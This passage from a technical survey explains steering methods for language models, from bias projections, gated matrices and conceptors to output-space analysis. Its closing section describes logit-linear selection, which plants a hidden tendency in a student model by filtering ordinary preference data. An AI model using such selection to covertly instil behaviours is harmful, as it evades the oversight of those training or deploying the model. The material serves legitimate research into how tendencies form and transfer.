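The projection methods look worse when judged on the targeted bias. Projecting out at one layer lowered the SS in 35% of experiments, and projecting out at five layers lowered it in 42.5%. An intervention with no systematic effect might lower it about half the time. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5%, though its effects varied widely between models. These results suggest that the directions from phrases like "He is" and "She is" had little to do with the stereotypes in the test. A better direction or an earlier layer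 might still work.

Training can cause similar side effects without any steering vector. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used direct preference optimization to train three models on BBQ's gender questions. Overall accuracy improved for most of the nine kinds of bias they measured. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, a drop that was not visible in overall accuracy.

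If overlap between directions causes some of these side effects, correcting for the overlap should reduce them. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tested such a correction on vectors for ethical values. The correction improved every type of direction on every model, with the largest gain for the type that overlapped most.

### Gender and the unfair use of gender

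A direction from "he" to "she" represents the concept of gender. Assuming that a nurse must be a woman is an unfair use of that concept. But a model also needs the concept to continue correctly with "he" when a text mentions a nurse and "his" patients.

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates the difference with two prompts. After "The salesperson laughed because", a fair model should give "he" and "she" similar probabilities. After "The king laughed because", it should strongly prefer "he". Removing gender altogether would even out the pronouns in both cases, correcting the bias about salespeople but also losing the fact that a king is male. The damage is greater in translation into German, where a doctor is either "der Arzt" (male) or "die Ärztin" (female). The correct hiring decision, by contrast, shouldn't depend on gender, so Karvonen and Marks could neutralise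 the whole concept with little risk of this kind.

*Acmite* (2026) applies the same distinction to longer responses. Its instructions are to rewrite a response only if it introduces gender the task doesn't need, assigns roles or traits by gender, or reinforces a stereotype. Gender that the task explicitly requires may stay.

A test made up only of prompts like the one about the salesperson can't tell whether an intervention removed the stereotype or the concept, because either would even out the pronouns. The test also needs prompts that state a gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore give each word two scores from −1 (female) to 1 (male), one for its stereotype and one for its factual gender. "Plumber" has a high stereotype score, for instance, while "waitress" has a low factual one. They then fit the equation

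P(he) − P(she) = a × stereotype + b × fact + c

to the model's predictions. A good intervention brings a close to 0 and leaves b unchanged.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, fitted a similar equation to the logarithm of P(he)/P(she). They compared three ways of removing a stereotype direction from the last layer of Llama 3 8B. The table shows how many times larger P(he)/P(she) becomes when a score rises by 1, so a value of 1 means no effect:

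| Removal method | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL, an ordinary projection | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE, their new method | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods almost eliminated the effect of the stereotype, so they would have scored about the same on a test for stereotypes alone. The ordinary projection also removed most of the effect of factual gender, although the researchers had used stereotypes to estimate the direction it projected out.

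This happens because the two directions overlap. Suppose male and female stereotypes differ by (1, 0) in the activations, while "king" and "queen" differ by (1, 1). Projecting out (1, 0) sets the first number of every activation to 0, which reduces the difference between "king" and "queen" to (0, 1). SPLICE removes the stereotype difference and preserves the difference between "king" and "queen". In this example, it would replace the first number with a copy of the second, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 0) and (1, 1) stays the same.

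The choice between these methods usually makes little difference to a new linear classifier trained on the altered activations. The classifier can learn to predict gender from (0, 1) as easily as from (1, 1). Holstege and colleagues prove that the predictions are identical when training has a single best solution and no penalty on large weights. But a language model's own weights stay fixed after the edit, and they were trained to use (1, 1).

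SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers, and in Llama 2 7B it raised the effect of factual gender from 15.71 to 24.27.

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a model's weights to remove stereotypical gender information while trying to preserve factual gender information. In Llama 3 8B, editing without this protection cut the stereotype coefficient a from 0.262 to 0.084 and the factual coefficient b from 0.333 to 0.157. With protection, b fell only to 0.209, but a also fell only to 0.140. Some of the protection therefore came from removing less gender information of both kinds.

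BBQ makes a similar check possible for other biases. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say which teacher is good. The ambiguous version gives no further information. The other version mentions the man's longer experience and the woman's bad reviews, so the man is the correct answer. A vector that only made a model say "Not answerable" more often would raise accuracy on the first version and lower it on the second. Siddique and colleagues' main results combine both versions, so they can't show how much of the 12.8-point gain came from fairer judgment and how much from declining to answer more often.

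## Using a matrix instead of a vector

A fixed steering vector pushes every activation by the same amount, but a tendency may appear only in some contexts. For example, when Gupta and colleagues subtracted their directions from Qwen's activations, they fixed some wrong answers but spoiled nearly as many correct ones. A push that grew with how strongly the model tended to follow the cue might have preserved more correct answers. Researchers can build such a push by replacing the vector with a matrix.

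### From a fixed push to a gated one

Ordinary steering replaces the activation h with h + αv. A gated push uses a second vector, s, to decide how much of v to add:

h′ = h + α(s·h)v

Suppose that activations have two numbers. The first measures how far the model leans toward caving, and the second measures how confident a hint the user has given (the numbers are invented). Let v = (−1, 0), which pushes against caving, and s = (0, 1), which reads the hint. The table compares a fixed push at strength 2, a gated push at strength 1, and projecting out the first number:

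| Prompt | Activation | Fixed push | Gated push | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Tentative hint | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Confident hint | (5, 4) | (3, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |

The fixed push is right for the tentative hint, too weak for the confident one, and unnecessary when there is no hint. The gated push undoes exactly what each hint added. Projecting out also removes the effect of both hints, but it deletes the 1 that was there without any hint, which the model may have been using for something else.

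The gated push is a matrix because it can be written as (I + αvsᵀ)h. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and vsᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢ × sⱼ. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. Whatever h is, vsᵀ turns it into a multiple of v, so vsᵀ has rank one. (The vocabulary varies: *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses "rank-1 steering" for adding a single fixed vector.)

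Projecting out a direction is a special case where s and v are both the unit vector u and α is −1. Setting α to −2 reverses the component along u instead of removing it.

This kind of gate adds some multiple of v whenever s·h is nonzero, and if s·h is negative, it pushes in the opposite direction from v. A researcher can avoid this by adding v only when s·h exceeds some threshold, but the edit can then no longer be written as a matrix.

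To handle several directions, a researcher adds several gated pushes:

h′ = h + (s₁·h)v₁ + (s₂·h)v₂ + …

With r terms, the added matrix has rank at most r. One term could respond to a user's guess and another to a cited source, each pushing along its own direction. LM-Steer, which transforms the final activation just before the logits, can use a matrix like this. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) implements LM-Steer with rank 64. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) combines fixed and gated pushes to control which language a model answers in. It adds a fixed vector from one language to another, then a trained low-rank correction that depends on the activation.

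Matrices can also correct differences that no vector can. In an earlier example, caving activations sat at −3 and 3 on some axis and resisting ones at −1 and 1, so the difference of means was 0. Multiplying by one third maps the caving activations onto the resisting ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that generalises this by replacing h with Wh + b. The method calculates W and b directly, so that activations with an unwanted property have the same mean and spread as activations with a desired one.

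### Conceptors

A projection either keeps a direction or removes it. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tested a softer alternative. A conceptor is a matrix that shrinks each direction by an amount fitted to a cloud of example activations. The researcher records n activations while the model does the desired thing, stacks them as the rows of a matrix X, and computes

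R = XᵀX / n

C = R(R + γ⁻²I)⁻¹

R measures how large the activations are along each direction and which of their components vary together. The aperture γ controls how much of the activation C keeps along each direction. Steering replaces the activation h with βCh, where β scales the whole result.

Along each of the cloud's main axes, C multiplies an activation by λ / (λ + γ⁻²), where λ is the average squared size of the examples along that axis. Postmus and Abreu found that an aperture γ of 0.1 was at or near the best value throughout, so γ⁻² is 100. An activation then keeps 90% of its component along an axis with λ = 900, half along one with λ = 100, and about 1% along one with λ = 1. This squeezes a new activation toward the ellipsoid where the examples lie, whereas adding a vector moves it the same distance wherever it started.

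The experiments used GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, on simple word tasks. For example, the researchers recorded activations on prompts that listed pairs of opposites, then steered the model to give the opposite of a new word without any examples in the prompt. The conceptor beat addition on every task in both models. These are the best accuracies for GPT-J:

| Task | Adding a vector | Adding a centred vector | Conceptor |
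|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capitals of countries | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |

The first column is a weak baseline. Its vector is the average activation on the task prompts, so it includes whatever all prompts have in common. Centring subtracts a general average, which makes the vector more like a difference of means. This alone closed about two thirds of the gap on capitals and a third on opposites. Each figure is the best over all layers and settings, and the conceptor has an extra setting to tune. That advantage is unlikely to explain a lead of 20 points or more. However, these are word tasks in old models, and Postmus and Abreu left the effect on general abilities to later work.

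Conceptors can be combined by rules resembling logic. I − C acts as "not C", because it keeps what C removes, and similar formulas give "and" and "or". On three tasks that combined two functions, such as translating a word into French and giving its opposite, joining two conceptors with "and" worked better than averaging two steering vectors. On the French task, the combined conceptor also beat a vector computed from examples of the combined task.

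The method needs more examples than a difference of means. It also needs more memory, since a conceptor for activations of 4,096 numbers takes 67 megabytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for a vector. It need not run slower, because an engineer can multiply the conceptor into the weight matrices that come next.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

A change to a model's weights can amount to a gated push. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without using gradients. This small open model has a strong tendency to repeat the same few lines of reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its attempts hit the 32,768-token limit. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, that share fell to 33% and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

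*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how the edit works. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text made progress on a problem and the other kept repeating the same steps. Astra ran the texts through Qwen, took the difference of means at one layer, and scaled it to length 1. The result is the loop direction u.

Astra then edited the matrix W at the end of the MLP in two layers. This matrix turns the MLP's 3,584 internal numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on, into the 1,024 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Each internal number multiplies one column of W, so the output is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …. Astra replaced a column wⱼ with

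wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

At α = 1, this removes the column's component along the loop direction. At α = 6, it reverses the column's effect, so a column that pushed by 1 toward looping now pushes by 5 away from it.

Every edited column changes by a multiple of u, so the whole change to W is the rank-one matrix usᵀ, where sⱼ is −α(u·wⱼ) for edited columns and 0 for the rest. At each token, this change adds (s·a)u to the residual stream. If the edited columns would have pushed by 2 toward looping, then at α = 6 the edit adds −12 along u, which leaves a push of 10 away from looping. If they would have contributed nothing along u, the edit adds nothing. The only difference from the earlier formula is that the gate, s·a, depends on the MLP's internal activations a instead of the residual stream.

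Astra chose the columns and the strength by trial and error on maths training problems. The unedited model solved about 9% of these, and an edit along a random direction raised that only to 12.5%. Edits along u did much better:

| Columns edited in each layer | α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 33% |
| All | 2 | 43% |
| All | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, also describe the edit as a special case of activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved the edit further by keeping Astra's direction and training the gate, which they call a "sensing vector". A plausible reason is that Astra's formula ties the gate to how much each column already wrote along u, while a trained gate can also use activations that indicate a loop without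 contributing to it.

Barry instead chose the gate by setting targets for s·a. It should be at or below some negative number on tokens deep inside a loop, and close to 0 on tokens from productive reasoning. These conditions are linear in s, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can look for the smallest s that comes closest to meeting them. The calculation took a couple of minutes, compared with about 8 hours for Astra's search. The resulting edit needed only 8 columns per layer and did about as well as Astra's, scoring 51.7% on MATH-500 compared with 50.9% in the same test.

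The choice of examples for u also mattered. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real attempts. The advantage was smaller in Barry's results. A direction from Qwen's own looping and productive text scored 47.8% on MATH-500 and did slightly better than Astra's direction on a test of instruction following.

It is less clear that the push had to be gated, since Barry also reports that a steering vector achieves the same result. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to find the weights in the same Qwen model that mattered most for producing correct answers, and trained only those weights, at most 139,750 of them. In each of the first three layers, the gradient picked out one internal number that hardly changes from token to token. If such a number is always about 5, then adding d to its column of weights always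 adds about 5d to the output, a fixed vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those columns. The edit therefore gave the model bias terms, which its designers had left out.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 6.7%. With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with Syed's at half strength scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone, so each edit fixes something that the other doesn't.

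These edits removed a tendency to loop that had been hiding Qwen's mathematical ability, but they did not necessarily improve that ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that the unedited model already scores 44% to 52% in its default setting, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. When Astra edited Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the maths score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

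Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Astra did more than look at the weights to find the problem. It wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems, as a human engineer might. A related test supports the objection. Astra failed to identify a sycophantic version of Gemma 3 by analysing the model's weights with Python, but succeeded in all three attempts when it could also see the model's attention patterns.

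The procedure doesn't depend on Astra. *Steer2Edit* converts existing steering vectors into rank-one edits to individual components of a model. Each edit has an output direction, an input direction that acts as the gate, and a strength. The method also limits the overall size of the edits.

### Neurons as gated vectors

In an unedited model, a neuron consists of one internal number of an MLP, called its activation, and the matching column of W. The column is a fixed vector, and the activation sets how much of it is added to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

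A neuron's gate is more selective than the one in a rank-one matrix. In many current models, the neuron takes two dot products with the incoming activation, passes one through a function that maps large negative values to nearly zero, and multiplies the results. The neuron can therefore stay nearly off in most contexts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's prediction error by only 2.9%.

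Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because many of them respond to unrelated inputs. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that what a neuron adds is often simpler than what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on two unrelated texts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but the vector it adds means "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

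Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for steering models and detecting harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without training on labelled examples, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and what their vectors contribute to the output. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword or similarity searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

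That difference makes sense if a tendency involves many neurons. A single column may be enough to push a model toward some behavior, while recognizing every context that calls for the behavior takes many gates. The steering test used the neurons' output vectors, so it mainly supports the idea that the columns are meaningful directions, and is weaker evidence that the model's own gates open in the right contexts.

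### Subtracting a difference between weights

The edits so far changed particular columns along a chosen direction. A cruder method treats all of a model's weights as one very long vector. Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi (2024), in *Bias Vector*, made a model more biased on purpose, recorded how its weights changed, and subtracted that change from the original:

θ_debiased = θ − λ(θ_biased − θ)

Here θ stands for the original weights and λ for the strength. The biased version comes from training the model on 8,498 stereotyped sentences about race, profession, gender and religion. One advantage is that nobody has to write unbiased training data.

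They tested it on three older models, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, with a benchmark that measures how closely a model associates groups with attributes, such as women with the arts. A score of 0 means no bias. At λ = 1, the average score fell from 0.672 to 0.447 for BERT, from 0.675 to 0.534 for ALBERT, and from 0.733 to 0.570 for RoBERTa. Performance on a set of standard language tasks hardly changed after the usual fine-tuning. At λ = 10, ALBERT's performance on those tasks fell by about 31%, and at λ = 100 performance dropped sharply.

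Vectors for a single kind of bias worked much less well. Subtracting the gender vector from ALBERT raised its average bias score to 0.736. The experiment compared the altered models only with the unaltered ones, so it can't separate the effect of the stereotypes from that of reversing 30 rounds of training on short sentences.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reduces this problem by fine-tuning the model twice, once on responses that show a trait and once on responses that show its opposite. It then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, so whatever the two have in common cancels out, as in a difference of means. For sycophancy, the resulting weight change often carried over to new kinds of prompts better than activation steering.

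### The cost of a better fit

For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers and a gated push has 8,192. A rank-64 matrix has about 524,000, and a full matrix has almost 17 million. A weight difference has as many as the model. More numbers can fit more behavior, including behavior that has little to do with how the model works. A full matrix can map any 4,096 independent activations to any 4,096 targets, so success on the examples used to fit it is not evidence about the model.

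Testing on new examples solves only part of this problem. Suppose the false hints in a dataset tend to be shorter than the true ones. A trained gate could add a new rule to the model by pushing against caving whenever a hint is short. This rule would work on new questions from the same dataset, even if hint length had no influence on whether the original model caved.

Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. The model is unlikely to represent all four tasks as one direction, so the vector probably works without matching how the model represents them. This can happen even more easily with a trained matrix, which has far more freedom than a vector.

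One check is to fit a matrix of the same size to shuffled labels or an arbitrary behavior. If that works equally well, the original fit is poor evidence of a representation. Another check is to restrict the edit until it stops working. Barry's smallest edits use 8 gate values in each of two layers and a loop direction that Astra computed from four pairs of texts, without training it on maths scores. Their success is better evidence that the direction matters for looping than the same score from a freely trained matrix would be.

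## Tendencies as vectors and matrices in output space

A researcher can describe some tendencies without looking inside the model, using only the probabilities it gives to different outputs. For instance, the researcher can write a preference for an answer letter as a vector with one entry per letter, and subtracting it can correct the preference.

### A preference for an answer letter

Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, estimates this vector by asking a question with no content. The researcher keeps the usual format of the prompt but replaces the question with a placeholder such as "N/A", then records the probability of each letter. A model with no letter preference would give them all the same probability, since none of them is correct. The researcher divides the model's probabilities on each real question by these baseline probabilities and rescales the results so that they add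 up to 1. For example (the numbers are invented):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty question | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Real question | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Real divided by empty | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The correction changes the model's choice from A to B. A was the most likely answer to the real question, but replacing the empty question with the real one lowered A's probability and raised B's.

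Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms. In this example, the method subtracts (log 0.5, log 0.3, log 0.2), or about (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61), from the log-probabilities on every question. Softmax ignores any number added to all the entries, so adding 1.61 to each of them gives an equivalent vector that is easier to read: (0.92, 0.41, 0). A has a head start of 0.92 over C, and B has one of 0.41. (The division is also a matrix operation. It multiplies the probabilities by a matrix with 2, 3.33 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.)

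A fixed boost to an answer letter's score, like a vector added at the last layer, has the most effect when the model is unsure. A letter preference that shows up only on hard questions could therefore still be a single fixed vector.

The method assumes that the head start is the same on real questions as on the empty one. This may be wrong, because an empty question is an odd input. Swapping the options tests the assumption. Suppose A's log-probability is 1.4 above B's in the original order and 0.6 below it after the swap. The swap reverses the effect of the options' content but not of the letters. A's head start over B is therefore the average of 1.4 and −0.6, which is 0.4, and the content accounts for the other 1.0. If the preference is a fixed vector, every question should give a value near 0.4. If the values vary widely, no single vector can correct the preference, and the researcher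 has to run each question in both orders.

### Constants that favour frequent words

Some models have a fixed vector of this kind in their weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found one in GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models. Just before computing the logits, both models normalise an activation and add a constant vector b. In GPT-2, a token with the stored vector w then gets the logit

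(normalised activation)·w + b·w

The term b·w doesn't depend on the text, so it shifts each token's score by an amount that is the same in every context. In the smallest GPT-2, these shifts had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often the tokens occur in the training data.

To measure the effect, Kobayashi and colleagues removed the constant and compared each model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training data. The table shows the KL divergence between the two, which is 0 if they match and grows as they differ:

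| Model | With the constant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the constant, the models gave too much probability to rare words and too little to common ones. The effect was large in the smallest GPT-2 model and slight in the two largest.

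This tendency is mostly useful, since common words are more likely. Removing the constant from the smallest GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human-written text, from 19.4 to 65.9. But halving the constant in GPT-2 large made the generated text slightly more varied and raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 12.9.

*Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model could favour frequent words without such a constant. Any final activation is the average activation over many texts plus a deviation. The average adds the same amount to a token's logit in every text, just as b does. If this amount mainly determines the token's average probability, the logarithm of that probability should be close to a linear function of the token's stored vector. A linear fit explained 86% to 89% of the variation in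 four models with up to 6 billion parameters, while random vectors explained almost none. This may be why the larger GPT-2 models hardly need the constant.

Cho and colleagues then tested whether the direction they had found controls token probabilities. They moved the stored vectors of individual tokens along it, aiming to make each token up to 20 times more or less probable. The resulting probabilities typically missed their targets by a factor of about 1.2 in the smallest GPT-2 and about 1.9 in GPT-2 XL.

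### A matrix on the output word vectors

A head start is the same in every context. LM-Steer, the method mentioned earlier that transforms the final activation, lets the change depend on context. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023), it replaces the stored vector e of every token with

e′ = e + εWe

where W is a matrix and the number ε sets the strength. Training adjusts only W. The model with +ε learns to predict texts in the desired style, and the model with −ε learns to predict texts in the opposite style, if there are any.

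Changing the stored vectors has the same effect as changing the final activation c. The logit is the dot product of the two, so

c·(e + εWe) = (c + εWᵀc)·e

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Suppose that c = (1, 2) and e = (3, 1), so that the logit is 5, and that εW has a 1 in its first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. Applied to e, it gives (4, 1), and the new logit is 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. Applying the transposed matrix to c instead gives (1, 3), and the new logit is 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. Moving the matrix from one side to the other works for every token at once, so a researcher can't tell from the outputs which side it was on.

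The change in the logit, ε(c·We), depends on the activation c. Han and colleagues compared LM-Steer with a change that is the same in every context, a trained offset for each token's logit. They steered GPT-2 toward positive or negative text, starting from prompts that the unsteered model tended to continue positively, negatively or either way. The table shows the percentage of positive continuations:

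| Prompt | Target | No steering | Fixed offset | LM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Positive | 50.0 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.0 | 25.6 | 41.2 |
| Neutral | Negative | 50.0 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Positive | Negative | 99.1 | 73.7 | 54.8 |

On neutral prompts, the fixed offset did almost as well as the matrix. A preference for words like "wonderful" over words like "terrible" seems to account for most of the effect there. When the prompt favored the opposite sentiment, the matrix did clearly better. But the matrix has roughly 1.5 million adjustable numbers and the offset has about 50,000, so the gap may partly reflect a better fit to the training texts.

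The two methods were closer on toxic language. Han and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt, scored their toxicity from 0 to 1, and averaged the highest scores across prompts. The average was 0.53 for the smallest GPT-2 without steering. For GPT-2 large, it was 0.27 with the fixed offset and 0.25 with LM-Steer.

### The logit matrix

A fixed vector over answer letters can't represent a model's tendency to cave to a hint, because the suggested letter changes. Flattery is also hard to describe one token at a time, since it depends on the content of the whole response. Representing such tendencies in output space requires vectors that stand for whole responses.

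Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, provide a starting point. They imagine an enormous table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. In a simplified version, each entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that continuation after that beginning. Here is a tiny piece of such a table, in which the beginnings are instructions to the model (the numbers are invented):

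| Instruction | Praises a weak poem | Criticises the same poem | Names the capital of France |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| "Be agreeable" | −1 | −6 | −2 |
| "Be blunt" | −4 | −3 | −2 |

The third row is 1.5 times the first row minus 0.5 times the second. The table has rank 2 because two rows, combined using coefficients like these, are enough to build the rest. In a table of rank d, we can give each row and each column a vector of d numbers so that every entry is the dot product of its row's vector and its column's vector.

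The softmax formula guarantees low rank for a single next token, since every logit is a dot product of an activation and a stored vector. For longer continuations, Golowich and colleagues show that the rank could, in principle, grow exponentially with the length of the text, so they had to measure it.

They took about 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, ran the model on every pairing, and tabulated the logits of 50 likely next tokens. (Next-token values are enough because the log-probability of a long response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.) They then split the table into independent components, ordered from largest to smallest. The size of the i-th component was roughly proportional to 1/i^a, with an exponent a of 0.536 for OLMo-7B and 0.561 to 0.573 for four smaller models, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In an untrained copy of OLMo-1B,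 the exponent was 0.374.

When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of components can approximate the table to any chosen accuracy, however large the table becomes, whereas below 0.5 the number needed grows with the table. The exponent is above 0.5 for all the trained models and below it for the untrained one, so the structure comes from training.

However, the trained models are only just above the line. If the pattern held exactly for an infinite table, 10,000 components would capture only about half of the squared variation outside the largest component with an exponent of 0.536, and about three quarters with an exponent of 0.573. But Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, estimates that around 10,000 dimensions capture the vast majority of the structure. The measured tables can't settle this, because a table with 10,000 rows never has a rank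 above 10,000.

Tests of prediction are more convincing. In one, Golowich and colleagues shuffled tokens among the continuations, which turned them into nonsense. The relations between the rows stayed largely the same, so if the row for one beginning resembled a mixture of other rows, it still did after the shuffling. Different trained models also shared many of these relations.

Another test used the relations to generate text. It expressed a target prompt as a weighted combination of 40,000 other prompts, then generated a continuation by combining the logits that OLMo-1B gave after those other prompts. Over 15 tokens, the total KL divergence from the model's real predictions was 2.85, compared with 6.46 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model and 10.79 for weights fitted only to the next token.

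The method still worked when the other prompts were scrambled text, with a total divergence of 4.95. A target prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, for example, led to continuations about its owners and its broadcasts to Tulsa. To find the weights, the researchers still had to use the target prompt, running the model on it with thousands of scrambled continuations.

### An instruction as a vector

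Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, apply this structure to tendencies. They treat an instruction s as the beginning of the text, and a prompt p with a response r as the continuation. If the table has low rank, there are vectors φ(s) and ψ(p, r) such that

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Writing ∅ for no instruction and subtracting the same formula for that case gives

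log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩

In the log-linear model, the vector φ(s) − φ(∅) represents the tendency that instruction s produces, and its dot product with ψ(p, r) predicts how much more or less likely each response r becomes.

For the small table, let φ(∅) be (1, 0) and φ("Be agreeable") be (1, 2), so the tendency is (0, 2). If ψ is (−3, 1) for praising the poem, its dot product with the tendency is 2, and the log-probability rises from −3 to −1. If ψ is (−4, −1) for criticising it, the log-probability falls by 2. Naming the capital of France has ψ = (−2, 0), so its log-probability does not change.

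The vector plays the same role as a steering vector, but it is defined only by the model's outputs and doesn't belong to any layer. This makes it easier to compare models, because two models can assign probabilities to the same response even if their activations have different dimensions and nothing in common.

The formula also suggests how fine-tuning could produce a tendency. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, assume that training leaves the vectors ψ(p, r) almost unchanged and mainly moves φ(∅), the model's default. Ordinary fine-tuning tries to maximise the sum of the log-probabilities of the training responses, which is approximately

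⟨φ(∅), ψ(p₁, r₁) + ψ(p₂, r₂) + …⟩

Training should therefore move the default toward the sum of the examples' vectors. If that sum points partly along φ(s) − φ(∅), the model should start behaving as if it had received the instruction s.

No single example has to point far in that direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 25,000 examples contributes 0.02 along the tendency and 1 in an unrelated direction that varies randomly between examples. The contributions along the tendency add up to 500. The unrelated ones mostly cancel, leaving a total length of about √25,000, or 158. The tendency therefore dominates the sum, even though it is only a small part of each example.

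### Selecting data that teaches a tendency

Aden-Ali and colleagues used this idea to plant tendencies in a model through ordinary training data. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a preference dataset, in which each prompt p has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. A model called the teacher scores each pair by how much the instruction s strengthens its preference for r⁺:

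score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose that the two responses have log-probabilities of −40 and −46 with the instruction, and −41 and −45 without it. The teacher's preference for r⁺ is 6 with the instruction and 4 without, so the score is 2. In the log-linear model, this score is approximately

⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)⟩

so a high score means that the difference between the two responses points along the tendency. As Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, explains, the method divides the score by the length of the responses, discards negative scores and keeps a chosen fraction of the highest ones. Another model, the student, then trains on the selected pairs by direct preference optimization, without seeing the instruction.

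The same score could also be applied to single responses, but Aden-Ali and colleagues expect it to work less well. Responses in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset tend to share a direction, such as helpfulness, so training on any subset would push the model in that direction. Subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one removes much of what they share, as in a difference of means, and leaves a wider variety of directions to select from.

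The main experiments used Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as the teacher. The researchers kept the top 10% of pairs and removed examples directly related to the instruction. They tested three kinds of tendency:

- **A favourite animal.** The instruction told the teacher to love an animal and bring it up in everything it wrote. The researchers removed every example that mentioned the animal, then asked the student ten general-knowledge questions, 100 times each. Asked about personal budgeting, one student warned about "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.
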